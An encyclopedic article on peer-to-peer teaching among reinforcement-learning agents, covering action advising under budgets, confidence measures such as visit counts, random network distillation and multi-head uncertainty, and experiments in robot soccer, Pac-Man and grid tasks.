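# Peer-to-Peer Teaching Among Reinforcement-Learning Agents: Action Advising and Value-Function Distillation

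## What does it mean for learning agents to teach one another?

Peer-to-peer teaching is a family of methods in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several programs, or agents, learn a task by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent passes on some of what it has learned, so the group may need less practice than its members would alone. Unlike an ordinary teacher, a peer is still learning the task. Researchers have mostly tried two methods. In action advising, one agent (the teacher) tells another (the student) which action to take in the student's current state. In value distillation, the student trains its own estimates of future reward to match the teacher's. Most of the founding results date from 2013 to 2021 and grew out of older work in which an expert that had finished learning taught a beginner.

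In *Learning to Teach in Cooperative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Omidshafiei, Kim and colleagues (2018) placed two agents in a hallway of 17 cells. Each agent can move left or right and observes only its own position, and the pair earns a reward of +1 for reaching opposite ends. Suppose that after some practice, agent A has explored mostly the left half and agent B mostly the right. Neither has mastered the task, but when A enters the right half, B already has usable estimates for those cells and A has none, so advice from B could save A a good deal of exploration.

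### Learning by trial and error

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process, described in *A Survey on Transfer Learning for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Da Silva and Costa, 2019). At each step the agent observes a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r and arrives in a new state s′. It does not know beforehand how actions change the state or which actions earn rewards, so it must learn from the samples it collects. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy, here called the task policy to distinguish it from any rule about when to teach. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards, where a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 gives later rewards less weight. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the eighth step from now counts for 0.9⁷, or about 0.48.

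Many algorithms get there by way of Q-values. Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the total discounted reward that follows from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. The full set of these estimates is the agent's value function. In the hallway a table of 34 numbers can hold it, two for each cell. Q-learning, the best-known of these algorithms, revises one entry after every move:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · max Q(s′, a′))

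The learning rate α sets how much weight the new evidence gets against the old estimate, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in the new state. For example, agent B is in cell 15, two moves from the right-hand end, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. Its estimate for moving right is 0.2. It moves right, receives no reward, and arrives in cell 16, where its best estimate is 0.8. The new evidence is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so its estimate for moving right from cell 15 rises to 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.72 = 0.46.

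If agent A is in the same cell with a table full of zeros, the same move gives 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0) = 0, so A learns nothing from making the right move. No entry in its table will change until the pair first reaches the reward. After that, the value spreads back from the end of the hallway by roughly one cell per visit. To find the reward, an agent must sometimes act against its estimates. In ε-greedy exploration, a common scheme, the agent acts at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q-value.

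Q-learning provably converges to the true values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, rewards are bounded, and the learning rate is suitable. In practice, the agent needs a great deal of experience. When a task has too many states for a table, the agent computes its Q-values from features of the state or with a neural network, which makes learning even more demanding. This is why researchers are interested in having agents learn from others that already have experience with the task.

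### What a team adds

The hallway is a cooperative task in which A and B share a reward. B can walk to the right-hand end and still earn nothing because A has not reached the left, and B cannot tell from the reward which of them fell short.

Each agent also sees only part of the state. When B is next to the end, it cannot observe where A is, so the same move from the same cell sometimes yields a reward of 1 and sometimes 0. A central controller that saw both positions and chose both moves would avoid this problem, and it is possible in principle when the agents share a single reward. Da Silva and Costa consider it infeasible for most domains because it requires too much communication and the joint problem is too large. Even in this example, the joint table would need 17 × 17 pairs of positions times 4 pairs of moves, or 1,156 entries, compared with 34 for each agent alone. A third agent would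 increase it to 39,304.

Teammates also change their behavior as they learn. As long as A tends to go left, B does better by going right. If A learns to favor the right instead, B's estimates become wrong even though the hallway has not changed. Researchers call such an environment non-stationary, and the convergence proof for a single Q-learner does not cover it. Advice can become wrong in the same way, because "go right" is good advice for A only while B tends to go left.

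### Learning from an action one did not choose

A student can learn from a move that another agent picked because the update rule above does not depend on who selected the action. It uses the state, the action, the reward and the next state, and then assumes the best available action from there on. This kind of learning is off-policy, meaning that the agent improves its estimates of one policy from experience that another policy generated. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, wrote that a student can treat advice as "a particularly lucky form of exploration". A would have tried some moves at random anyway, and B's advice only leads it to try a better one sooner.

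A student needs an algorithm that can learn from exploratory actions, but the algorithm doesn't have to be formally off-policy. Torrey and Taylor taught students that used Q-learning and others that used Sarsa, which is classed as on-policy because it updates toward the value of the next action the agent actually takes. The Sarsa students gained more from advice. Torrey and Taylor guess that this is because Sarsa takes exploration into account more than Q-learning does.

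The effect of advice also depends on the student's initial value estimates. If these are optimistic, every untried action looks better than a tried one, so after following a piece of advice the student tests the alternatives before repeating the advised action. Low initial estimates avoid this. Torrey and Taylor used them in all their 2013 experiments, so their positive results were shown only under that condition.

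Advice changes the student's estimates only through experience, one transition at a time. Distillation changes them more directly, by training one network to reproduce the outputs of another. Engineers first used it to compress a large trained model into a small one. Xue, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *Transfer Heterogeneous Knowledge Among Peer-to-Peer Teammates*, applied it between agents with no prior training. The agents share a sample of states and actions, and each publishes its predictions of future reward for that sample. Each then trains its own network toward its teammates' predictions, alternating this with ordinary learning. In the hallway, B would give A its predictions for the cells on the right instead of a single instruction. This is still less than copying a model, since the agents keep their network designs and private experience to themselves. But it requires the agents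 to have more in common than advising does. An adviser and its student need a shared set of actions, while Xue and colleagues also require that all agents face the same distribution of rewards, because otherwise one agent's predictions would be of little use to another.

Teaching in either form is meant to have a lasting effect on the student, unlike communication for coordination, which many multi-agent systems also use. If A signals "I am heading left" at the start of every episode, B can act on the signal but will need it again next time. If B tells A to move right from cell 12, the purpose is to change what A does in cell 12 later, when no one is advising. Omidshafiei and colleagues likewise hold that after advising ends, the agents should have effective task policies that no longer depend on a teammate's help at every step. A method should therefore be tested by scoring the student without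 advice, because scores taken during advising mix the student's knowledge with the teacher's. Torrey and Taylor did this by pausing training every few episodes and scoring the student with no advice, exploration or learning. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) lists teaching among the abilities that cooperative intelligence requires, and notes that learning to teach is difficult because the sign that teaching worked may come long after the teaching began.

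### The expert with a budget

Most work on peer teaching builds on a framework that assumed the teacher had finished learning. An early version appears in Clouse's doctoral thesis, *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning* (University of Massachusetts, 1996). Clouse replaced the human trainer of earlier studies with an automated one of moderate expertise, and the student asked for help whenever its confidence in a state was low. Clouse also concluded that too much advice can hamper the learner, according to *Simultaneously Learning and Advising in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (da Silva, Glatt and Costa, 2017).

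Torrey and Taylor turned this warning into a formal limit on advice. Their teacher has already learned an effective policy π, which stays fixed. It observes each state the student enters and each action the student takes, and it may recommend its own action, π(s), in at most n of those states, where n is the budget. It cannot inspect or change the student's internals. Torrey and Taylor gave three reasons for the budget: human students, whom they hoped to serve eventually, have limited patience; some settings restrict communication; and a teacher that differs a lot from its student can hinder its learning by advising too often.

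With a budget, the problem becomes one of timing. The simplest rule, early advising, spends the whole budget on the first n states the student meets, on the ground that beginners know least. Importance advising holds advice back for states where the choice of action matters. The measure of that is state importance, the gap between the teacher's highest and lowest Q-values:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

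Suppose a trained Pac-Man agent stands at a junction and values its moves at 120 points for up, 110 for left and 40 for down. The importance of this state, I(s), is the difference between the highest and lowest values, 120 − 40 = 80. The teacher advises if I(s) reaches a threshold t. The best threshold in one of Torrey and Taylor's experiments was 50, at which the teacher would give advice here, but in another it was 200, at which the teacher would save its advice. If all three moves were worth 120, the importance would be zero and any advice would be wasted. Clouse had introduced the same quantity to approximate the learner's confidence, computing it from the learner's own still-developing estimates. Torrey and Taylor computed it from the trained teacher's estimates, which are a better guide to how much the choice of move matters.

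The gap between the highest and lowest Q-values is still a crude guide to importance because it leaves out the values in between, as Taylor, Carboni and colleagues (2014) pointed out in *Reinforcement Learning Agents Providing Advice in Complex Video Games*. Four moves worth 0, 80, 80 and 80 have the same importance as four worth 0, 0, 80 and 80, but a random choice is wrong a quarter of the time in the first case and half the time in the second. They proposed using the variance of the Q-values instead, which is 1,200 in the first case and 1,600 in the second. They also proposed the mean absolute deviation, which is 30 and 40 and gives less weight to extreme values.

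Even in an important state, advice has no effect if the student was already going to choose the right action. Under mistake correcting, the student announces its intended action, and the teacher gives advice only if the state is important and the announced action differs from π(s). This requires extra communication at every step, so Torrey and Taylor treated it as an upper bound on what good timing could achieve. They also tried predictive advising, an approximation that needs less communication, in which the teacher trains a classifier on the student's past behavior to guess the intended action.

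The Pac-Man experiments gave the teacher a budget of 1,000 pieces of advice, about half the steps in a single well-played game, while the student trained for 1,000 games. Torrey and Taylor compared learning speed by the area under the learning curve (AUC), which sums performance over training. For students with a simple 16-feature view of the game, every rule beat learning alone. Importance advising did somewhat better than early advising, and mistake correcting did better still. For students with a richer 7-feature view, which allows higher scores but requires a more complicated policy, every rule except early advising gave a significant benefit. The benefit of the same budget therefore depended on when the teacher gave advice. For each pairing of teacher and student, Torrey and Taylor tried ten thresholds and reported the best, so the size of these gains reflects a well-tuned rule. A teacher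 working with a new student would still have to find a suitable threshold.

The rules also differ in who starts the exchange. Clouse's was student-initiated, meaning that the learner asks for advice. Torrey and Taylor's were teacher-initiated, which lets the better-informed agent choose the moment but requires it to watch the student constantly. Amir, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training*, pointed out that this demands sustained attention from human teachers, who may not be watching. They proposed jointly initiated advice, in which the student asks when it seems to need help and the teacher then decides whether the state merits an answer. Da Silva, Warnell and colleagues (2020), in *Agents Teaching Agents*, noted that constant observation can also use up an artificial teacher's power and bandwidth. Joint initiation also suits peers because a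 student can tell that its own estimates are based on little experience but not whether a teammate's are any better, which the teammate can help judge.

### When nobody is an expert

"No pre-trained expert" can mean that the teacher is not very good or, in a stronger sense, that it is still learning. Torrey and Taylor tested the weaker sense in *Towards Student/Teacher Learning in Sequential Decision Tasks* (2012). They stopped training their teachers after 20 episodes, well before the policies had settled, and students in a maze and a simple driving task still learned faster with these teachers than alone. The experiments in their 2013 budget paper support the same conclusion. Pac-Man agents that used 16 features levelled off at about 2,600 points and those that used 7 features at about 3,800, yet 16-feature teachers could speed up 7-feature students under mistake correcting and predictive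 advising, and the students went on to overtake their teachers. So a teacher need not be excellent, but in all these cases it had stopped learning before it began to teach.

In the stronger sense of teaching one another, the agents are peers who all start untrained and learn while they teach. Torrey and Taylor mention an early example, a 2003 scheme by Nunes and Oliveira in which peers asked each other for advice based on self-confidence and trust. Da Silva, Glatt and Costa presented theirs as the first advising framework for agents that learn simultaneously in one environment, where each agent's reward depends on what all of them do. Many of the methods designed around an expert teacher don't work as intended without one.

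A teacher that is still learning keeps changing its policy, so a student that asks twice about the same cell may get opposite answers, each consistent with the teacher's estimates at the time. State importance also becomes less reliable. If a peer's entry for "up" stands at 200 after one lucky game while its three untried moves are still at 0, the formula gives an importance of 200. That is well above the 80 of the trained agent's junction, but it reflects the order in which the peer happened to explore. For this reason, Da Silva, Glatt and Costa called the measure "likely to be misleading" among simultaneous learners. A fixed threshold is also a problem, because a peer whose estimates all start near zero may not reach it until late in training, when its teammates need advice least.

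The advice may also be wrong. Mistake correcting defines a mistake as a departure from π(s), which is sensible if π is an expert's policy. When two beginners disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. The problem persists in larger systems. *CCKS* (Zu, Lv and colleagues, 2026), which worked with simulated football and the strategy game StarCraft II, still listed blind obedience to poorly chosen teachers among the main faults of current advising methods. It added that the quality of advice depends on the match between the two agents as well as on the teacher's skill, since an experienced teammate may have nothing useful to offer an agent in a totally different situation.

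No agent stays the teacher for long. In the hallway, B can guide A on the right, and A can guide B on the left. Omidshafiei and colleagues let an agent ask for advice about its own state and advise a teammate elsewhere in the same step. Because agents both give and receive advice, the budget has to change too. Da Silva, Glatt and Costa gave every agent one allowance for receiving advice and a separate one for giving it.

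Da Silva, Glatt and Costa named three situations in which a non-expert's advice is likely to be useful. In the first, an agent enters a state that is new to it but familiar to a teammate. Xue and colleagues regard this as a normal by-product of learning, since chance alone sends agents into different parts of an environment and gives each one experience the others lack. In the second, an agent joins a team that has already been training for some time, as when a new robot arrives in a factory where others are at work. In the third, an agent's learning algorithm, or its way of representing the task, is less efficient than its teammates'. In Torrey and Taylor's driving task, for example, agents that divided the state space coarsely reached their final level in about 100 episodes, while agents with a finer division took about 300 to reach an equally good level.

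In each of these situations, the benefit comes from a difference between the agents. Identical learners that started together and have visited the same states have little to teach each other, and every message between them uses resources. An agent cannot directly observe which of these situations it is in. Da Silva, Glatt and Costa note that even the assumption that the adviser performs better than the agent it advises may be unrealistic if agents advise blindly, so each agent needs some way to judge how reliable its own policy is in the current state.

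## When should a learner ask for advice, and when should it answer, if nobody is an expert?

An expert teacher only has to decide whether a state is worth part of its advice budget, but a peer must first work out whether its own estimates for that state are any good. A peer can't judge this from state importance, the gap between an agent's highest and lowest Q-values, because a single attempt can create a gap.

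In the robot-soccer task that da Silva, Glatt and Costa used in 2017, attackers receive +1 for a goal and −1 if the goalkeeper catches the ball or it leaves the field, and they learn at a rate of α = 0.1. If an attacker kept its Q-values in a table that started at zero and scored from some position, its estimate for shooting there would rise to 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, while its estimates for passing and dribbling would stay at 0. If the goalkeeper caught the ball instead, the estimate for shooting would fall to −0.1. Either way, the importance of the state would be 0.1, ten times the experiment's threshold of 0.01, so one shot would be enough to make the attacker a teacher for that position. It would advise teammates to shoot if its own shot went in, and to do anything else if it didn't.

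In *An Advising Framework for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Da Silva, Glatt and Costa (2017) based an agent's decision to ask for or give advice on its experience of the state.

### A request, a reply and a vote

In their method, two agents form a pair for a single step, and only if both have reason to. The full version of the method, in da Silva, Glatt and Costa's longer paper, works as follows:

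1. An agent observes its state. If it has any asking budget left, it computes a probability of asking, which falls as its confidence grows, and draws at random whether to ask.
2. If it asks, it broadcasts a request to every teammate within reach. It includes its own observation if the teammates cannot see its state for themselves.
3. Each teammate with some answering budget left treats the student's state as if it were its own and computes a probability of answering, which rises with its confidence. It either replies with the action its task policy would choose there, which costs one unit of its answering budget, or ignores the request.
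4. The student takes the action that received the most votes and pays one unit of its asking budget. If nobody replies, it pays nothing and explores as usual.

Unanswered requests don't count against the budget, so the budget understates how much the agents communicate. A team of beginners may send many requests that nobody is confident enough to answer. In the experiments, an agent could ask about the same state only once per episode, which limited the number of such requests. Voting also helps little in a small team. With three agents, a student can get at most two replies, and if they differ there is no majority.

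The scheme assumes that teammates have the same set of actions, can interpret each other's observations, and either share a reward or would earn the same one in the same circumstances. Agents with conflicting goals would need some way to establish trust, which da Silva, Glatt and Costa left aside.

### Confidence from visit counts

Both probabilities depend on n, the number of times the agent making the decision has visited the state:

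P_ask = (1 + v_a)^(−√n)

P_give = 1 − (1 + v_g)^(−Ψ)

Agents ask less when the constant v_a is larger and answer more when the constant v_g is larger. Ψ, the teacher's confidence, has two versions. AdHocVisit uses Ψ = log₂ n, which works with any learning algorithm as long as the agent can count its visits. AdHocTD uses Ψ = √n × (max Q − min Q), which multiplies experience by state importance. TD stands for temporal-difference learning, the family of algorithms that includes Q-learning and Sarsa.

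An agent always asks for advice in a state it has never seen. The table gives the probabilities after that, with the constants from the soccer experiment: v_a = 0.5 throughout, v_g = 0.5 for AdHocVisit and v_g = 1.5 for AdHocTD.

| Visits to the state | Asking | Answering, AdHocVisit | Answering, AdHocTD, gap of 0.2 | Answering, AdHocTD, gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
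| 4 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.09 |

Under AdHocVisit, a teammate with 100 visits answers almost every request. Under AdHocTD, the same teammate answers 84% of requests if its Q-values differ by 0.2, but only 9% if they differ by 0.01, because it has learned that the choice hardly matters. The attacker that has taken one shot, with a gap of 0.1, would answer 9% of requests, rising to 60% if the gap were still 0.1 after 100 visits.

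AdHocTD corrects the one-shot problem only if rewards are small. In soccer, discounted rewards lie between −1 and 1, so a gap can't exceed 2. In a game scored like Pac-Man, one lucky run could open a gap of 200, and P_give would be practically 1 after a single visit, so the constant v_g has to suit the size of the rewards.

The agents also don't compare their confidence, because each uses only its own visit count. If two agents have both visited a state four times, AdHocVisit gives a 0.44 chance that one asks and a 0.56 chance that the other answers. About a quarter of the time, then, an agent spends budget on advice from a teammate that has visited the state exactly as often as it has.

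### Three beginners and a goalkeeper

Da Silva, Glatt and Costa tested both versions in Half Field Offense, a simplified form of simulated robot soccer. Three learning attackers faced a goalkeeper that followed the strategy of Helios, the 2012 champions of the RoboCup 2D league. An attacker with the ball could shoot, pass to the nearer or the farther teammate, or dribble. A built-in routine positioned attackers without the ball, so advice could only affect the player in possession.

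The attackers learned with a variant of Sarsa for 5,000 episodes, and the experimenters repeated each condition 50 times. Every 20 episodes, they switched off learning, exploration and advice, then had the team play 100 test episodes. All budgets were 1,000, roughly the number of steps in ten successful episodes.

One rival method was Torrey and Taylor's importance rule, with each agent assigned a fixed teammate as its teacher. The other was episode sharing, an idea from Tan in the 1990s, in which agents send each other the full record of a successful episode. Here each recorded step used one unit of budget. In a second scenario, one of the three attackers had trained beforehand. The table shows when teams using each method scored in a significantly different share of episodes than the same team without advice.

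| Method | All three start untrained | One has already trained |
|---|---|---|
| Importance rule | Worse from about episode 100 to 750 | Worse from 120 to about 650 |
| Episode sharing | Better from 600 to 800 | Better from about 350 to 550, from 2,600 to 3,000, and in the last 50 |
| AdHocVisit | Better from 1,400 to 1,900 and after 4,000 | Worse from 100 to 400, better from 1,750 |
| AdHocTD | Better from 1,400 | Better from about 1,300 |

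Among beginners, the importance rule used up its budget while it was doing harm, and afterwards the team did no better than one without advice. For about the first 700 episodes, attackers tended to try long shots as soon as they got the ball, which rarely worked. The advice came from policies at that stage, so it probably reinforced the habit. Episode sharing ran out of budget after 80 episodes, so its benefit was brief.

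AdHocTD finished with more than 60% of its budget unused, and AdHocVisit also had some left. The shorter paper, which uses a slightly different formula for answering, reports that AdHocVisit improved final performance by roughly 6%. Both versions also eventually needed about three fewer steps to score. These gains are modest and took more than a quarter of the training period to appear.

Another test added mistake correcting, in which students sent their intended action along with the request. The two AdHoc methods performed as well as before while using less of their budget. The importance rule also used its budget more slowly, but its results got worse because the misleading advice, which had stopped when the budget ran out in the original test, went on for longer. After episode 2,700, the team using this rule with mistake correcting did significantly worse than the team using it without,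 and it was still behind at the end of training.

The importance rule still did poorly with one trained agent in the group, because the two beginners kept giving bad advice. AdHocVisit also did harm between episodes 100 and 400 of that scenario. One likely reason is that visit counts rise quickly at the start, well before the policies improve, so beginners become willing to answer too soon. AdHocTD was never significantly worse than no advice in this scenario, and it beat AdHocVisit in most of the tests.

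The comparison can't show that state importance caused the failure, because the importance rule also used fixed pairs of agents, no requests from students, and a single threshold, whereas Torrey and Taylor had chosen the best of ten. AdHocTD uses the same gap between Q-values and did best, so the gap seems useful if agents give it less weight when they have little experience.

### When the same state never comes up twice

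Da Silva, Glatt and Costa called the visit count "a very coarse estimation" of a policy's quality. In large tasks, the count isn't useful even as a coarse estimate. If a state is a screen image or a long list of continuous measurements, the agent may never see exactly the same one twice, so every count would stay at zero or one. The agent needs a measure that treats a state as familiar when it resembles states the agent has already seen.

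İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2019), in *Teaching on a Budget in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the count with random network distillation, which other researchers had introduced in 2018 to encourage exploration. Each agent has two extra neural networks with the same design but different random initial weights. The target network stays fixed, while the predictor network learns to reproduce the target's output for the states on which the agent trains. The squared difference between their outputs measures a state's novelty. Suppose the target outputs (0.3, −1.2) for some state and the untrained predictor outputs (1.1, 0.4). The error is 0.8² + 1.6² = 3.2. After training on similar states, the predictor might output (0.4, −1.1), which reduces the error to 0.02. The target's outputs are arbitrary and only give the predictor something to learn, so the remaining error shows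 how much the predictor has trained on similar states.

In this scheme, an agent asks for advice if its error is above 10 and answers if its error is below 3. Between those values it does neither, which prevents most exchanges between equally inexperienced agents. In the simpler version, a confident teammate always replies. In the other, it replies only if its Q-values also differ by more than 1, which reintroduces the importance rule as a second filter.

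The test was a 10 × 10 grid in which three agents had to cover three landmarks as quickly as possible. İlhan and colleagues gave the agents in each team different training so that they would have something to teach one another. The first team had one untrained agent, one with 10,000 episodes of practice and one with 20,000. The agents in the second team each had 10,000 episodes, but on different layouts.

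In the first team, advice made little difference. The best setting, which used the importance filter, raised the AUC by about 2%, a difference that could be due to chance over ten runs. In the second team, advice without the filter raised the AUC by about 7%, from 105.5 to 112.7, and the final score from 0.86 to 0.89 of the best possible. With the filter, almost all the gain disappeared. İlhan and colleagues suggest that the gap may not reflect which states matter when each agent is competent only on its own kind of layout. They also point out that what an agent knows depends on the teammates it learned with, which no measure of novelty would reveal. Since every team included agents with prior training, the results don't show whether the method helps peers that all start untrained.

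### Disagreement inside one network

An agent can also measure its uncertainty from its value estimates. In *Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2020) argued that visit counts may not reflect the uncertainty of the agent's model, so an agent that relies on them may ask for advice it doesn't need. In their method, RCMP (Requesting Confidence-Moderated Policy advice), the student's network has several output layers, called heads, on top of shared lower layers. Each head produces its own Q-values and learns from its own errors. The heads start with different random weights, so their estimates differ at first and converge as they learn. The student's uncertainty is the variance of the heads' estimates for each action, averaged over the actions.

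Suppose three heads estimate the value of "right" as 0.9, 0.3 and −0.3 and of "left" as 0.4, 0.1 and −0.2. The variances are 0.24 and 0.06, and their average is 0.15. This is above the threshold of 0.11 used in one of the experiments, so the student would ask for advice. If the heads later give 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 for "right" and agree on "left", the average falls to about 0.003 and the student decides alone. The variance is meant to capture epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of information and shrinks with experience, rather than aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the environment and remains however long the agent trains.

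With two heads, the measured uncertainty jumped when the student met new situations, whereas with 100 it fell smoothly. Each extra head adds parameters to train, so the experiments used five.

In a small grid with an optimal teacher and holes to avoid, RCMP matched the importance rule while using less advice. It stopped asking early, whereas the importance rule spent its full budget. In 20 runs of the video game Pong, with a trained agent as teacher, RCMP did better than the importance rule, randomly timed advice and no advice, and again needed less help than the other advised students. These experiments test only when to ask, because the teacher was competent and never had to judge whether to answer.

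Disagreement between heads is now a common way to decide when to ask for advice. Nuttall (2022) noted that researchers had done little to compare it with other measures. The study tested it against two other ways of estimating a network's uncertainty.

Novelty and disagreement may be more closely related than their designs suggest. In *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) analyzed both for infinitely wide networks, an idealization that makes training mathematically tractable. They proved that in this limit the expected error of random network distillation equals, up to a constant factor, the variance among independently trained networks of the same design. They also showed that separate heads on a shared network behave as if independent.

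Their formula for the variance depends on the inputs the networks trained on but not on the answers they learned, so networks that all trained on the same wrong answers would agree as closely as networks that trained on the right ones. The result applies only loosely to RCMP, since real networks are finite and the targets in Q-learning shift as the estimates change. But it gives a reason to doubt that low disagreement is evidence of a good policy.

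### Familiar states and bad policies

All these measures rest on the assumption that an agent knows what to do in states it has often seen. İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2020), in *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty*, tested this assumption for the student by making the teacher available only from step 25,000 of 100,000 training steps. The student had to cross a 9 × 9 grid with pits within 50 steps to earn its only reward, and one move in ten was random. It rarely learned to do this alone, whereas the teacher knew the shortest path.

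By then, students that relied on state novelty or uncertainty had settled on poor policies. Because the grid was already familiar, they didn't request advice and learned nothing from a teacher that could have solved the task. When the teacher was present from the start, the same two measures had worked reasonably well.

The solution was to measure the novelty of advice instead of the novelty of states. The student again has a target and a predictor network, but it trains the predictor only on states in which it has received advice, so a state it has visited a thousand times without advice still counts as new. The probability of asking is the prediction error divided by a fixed constant, capped at 1. With this change, the student used advice from the teacher that arrived late.

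İlhan and colleagues also compared the measures in five simplified Atari games with a competent teacher available throughout. The table shows average final scores relative to early advising, which uses up the advice budget as fast as possible.

| Timing of requests | Budget of 50,000 | Budget of 250,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of advice | +20% | +17% |
| Novelty of the state | +17% | +11% |
| Uncertainty | +10% | +12% |
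| Random | +6% | +16% |
| No advice | −35% | −33% |

With the larger budget, students who asked for advice at random did almost as well as those who used the best measure to decide when to ask. Asking at random left students more chances to act on their own policies, and too much advice can delay the experience they need. Careful timing helped more when advice was scarce, although the experimenters had also tuned the constants for the smaller budget.

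Using the novelty of advice to decide when to ask suits a student with a fixed, competent teacher. Among peers, the first advice about a state may come from a beginner, and the student would then be less likely to ask again once a teammate knew better. İlhan and colleagues expected their version to reduce this problem because its predictor trains on one state at a time and partly forgets earlier ones, so old states gradually seem new again. They did not test it with a teacher that was still learning.

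The assumption is riskier when an agent gives advice, because its misplaced confidence also affects its teammates. Castagna's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, examined it for peers with no expert among them. In one test, an agent in a predator-and-prey game stayed in the same state and repeated the action "hold" 250 times, then switched to "rotate left". Ordinary random network distillation did not register the switch, because its only input is the state. By that measure, an agent that had stood still 250 times would count as fully confident in that state, although it had never tried any of the actions that might catch the prey.

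Castagna's alternative, sars-RND, feeds the networks the state, action, reward and next state together. Its uncertainty estimate jumped when the agent switched to the new action. This measure is finer but still tracks familiarity, so an agent that has made the same bad move many times will have low uncertainty about it. sars-RND also needs the outcome of an action, so an agent can use it to rate stored experience but not to judge directly whether it knows what to do next. Castagna used it to decide which agent should share its stored experience with the others.

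Castagna compared two ways of choosing the source agent: picking the one with the lowest average uncertainty, or the one with the best recent scores. In Cart-Pole, a simple balancing task, the choice made no clear difference. In the predator game, using uncertainty worked slightly better, but the advantage shrank as agents shared more experience. Castagna suspects that the most confident agents had filled their stores with visits to empty parts of the grid, where no action achieves anything. In a simulation of ride-sharing in Manhattan, with agents trained on demand from different times of day, the uncertainty method chose the same agent almost every time, and Castagna judged it unsuitable for choosing a source there.

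### Setting the threshold and judging the teacher

Castagna also tested direct advice between peers, using a version of İlhan and colleagues' 2019 method in which all agents share their states at every step and the most uncertain one receives advice from the others. Unlike in AdHocVisit and AdHocTD, the agents compare their confidence with one another. In the predator game, the advised team earned more reward, caught more prey and won more often than a team without advice. In Cart-Pole it performed as well as agents that learned alone, and in ride-sharing it did slightly worse. Castagna did not test the method in robot soccer, where constant comparison could have required 30 million messages during training.

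RCMP students in the same study had problems with their confidence even though their teachers were experts. In Cart-Pole, they scored very highly in the first 100 episodes, while following advice almost constantly. Their scores then declined, and from about episode 600 they were confident enough to stop asking and improved little. In robot soccer, where RCMP did very well, uncertainty fell sharply in the first few hundred episodes and then stayed within such a narrow range that it was hard to find a threshold separating the states where the agent needed help from the rest.

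A fixed threshold is awkward for any of these measures because their scale depends on the task and changes during training. İlhan's later thesis, *Accelerating Deep Reinforcement Learning via Action Advising*, proposes a way to tune such settings automatically as the student learns. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026), whose system relies on an expert, sets the threshold from the student's recent uncertainty, so that "high" means high for that stage of training. After following advice for a period, the student must also act alone for a while before it can ask again.

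*Energy-Based Transfer for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has a teacher give advice only in states that resemble those it was trained on. The teacher gave more advice as the student improved, because the student then reached more of these states. Familiarity is a reasonable guide here because the teacher had finished training before it began to advise. A peer that is still learning may be familiar with a state because it has repeatedly failed there, so its familiarity doesn't show that its advice is good.

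A student could instead judge an adviser by its suggestions. *Learning to Trust* (2025) represents an adviser's reliability as a number λ, which the student updates as it receives advice. In this model, the adviser suggests an action a with probability proportional to exp(λ · Q(s, a)). If two actions are worth 1 and 0, an adviser with λ = 0 picks between them at random, while one with λ = 2 suggests the better action 88% of the time. An adviser that keeps suggesting low-value actions therefore gets a low λ, however confident it is. But estimating λ requires the true values of the actions, which the method obtains by first solving the task without advice. Peers that are still learning the task don't have those values.

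## Can agents learn what to advise from how much a teammate learns?

In nearly all the methods described so far, the teacher decides only when to advise, and it suggests the action its own task policy would choose. But the best action for the task isn't always the one that teaches the student the most, and in a team, the teacher's best action can be wrong for the student.

Omidshafiei and colleagues used a small game in which this happens. Agents A and B each pick one of two actions, five times in a row, and both receive the same payoff:

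| | B picks action 1 | B picks action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A picks action 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A picks action 2 | 0.1 | 0 |

The pair does best if A always picks action 1 and B always picks action 2. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.95, five rounds at a payoff of 1 are worth 4.52. Suppose an expert in A's role teaches a beginner in B's role, and an expert in B's role teaches a beginner in A's role. If both experts recommend their own best action, beginner B picks action 1 and beginner A picks action 2. They get 0.1 per round, for a discounted total of 0.45. Torrey and Taylor's importance rule, with expert teachers, also scored 0.45 in this game.

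### The best player is not always the best teacher

A teacher's best action can also be poor advice when both agents have the same role. The teacher's Q-value for an action estimates the return if the teacher then follows its own policy, but a student that receives occasional advice goes back to a different and usually worse policy. Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas (2017) pointed out in *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* that advice can mislead such a student. For example, a skilled Pac-Man agent might recommend a risky corridor because it knows how to get out, but the student does not.

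The experiment used six trained Pac-Man agents as teachers. Five used Q-learning with different discount factors. The sixth used R-learning, which has no discount factor and values an action by how far the rewards that follow exceed the agent's long-run average. Each teacher advised new students at every fourth step, up to 1,000 times. The R-learning agent was the weakest player, averaging about 2,490 points against 3,630 for the best. Yet it was one of the two most helpful teachers, and it improved the scores of every type of student in the experiment. A Q-learning teacher with a discount factor of 0.2 significantly harmed students with the same discount factor.

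Teachers that played more consistently tended to be more helpful. In a follow-up with 30 teachers that differed only in their training experience, the correlation between a teacher's inconsistency (the standard deviation of its scores divided by their mean) and its student's score was −0.3, so consistency explains only a small part of how helpful a teacher is.

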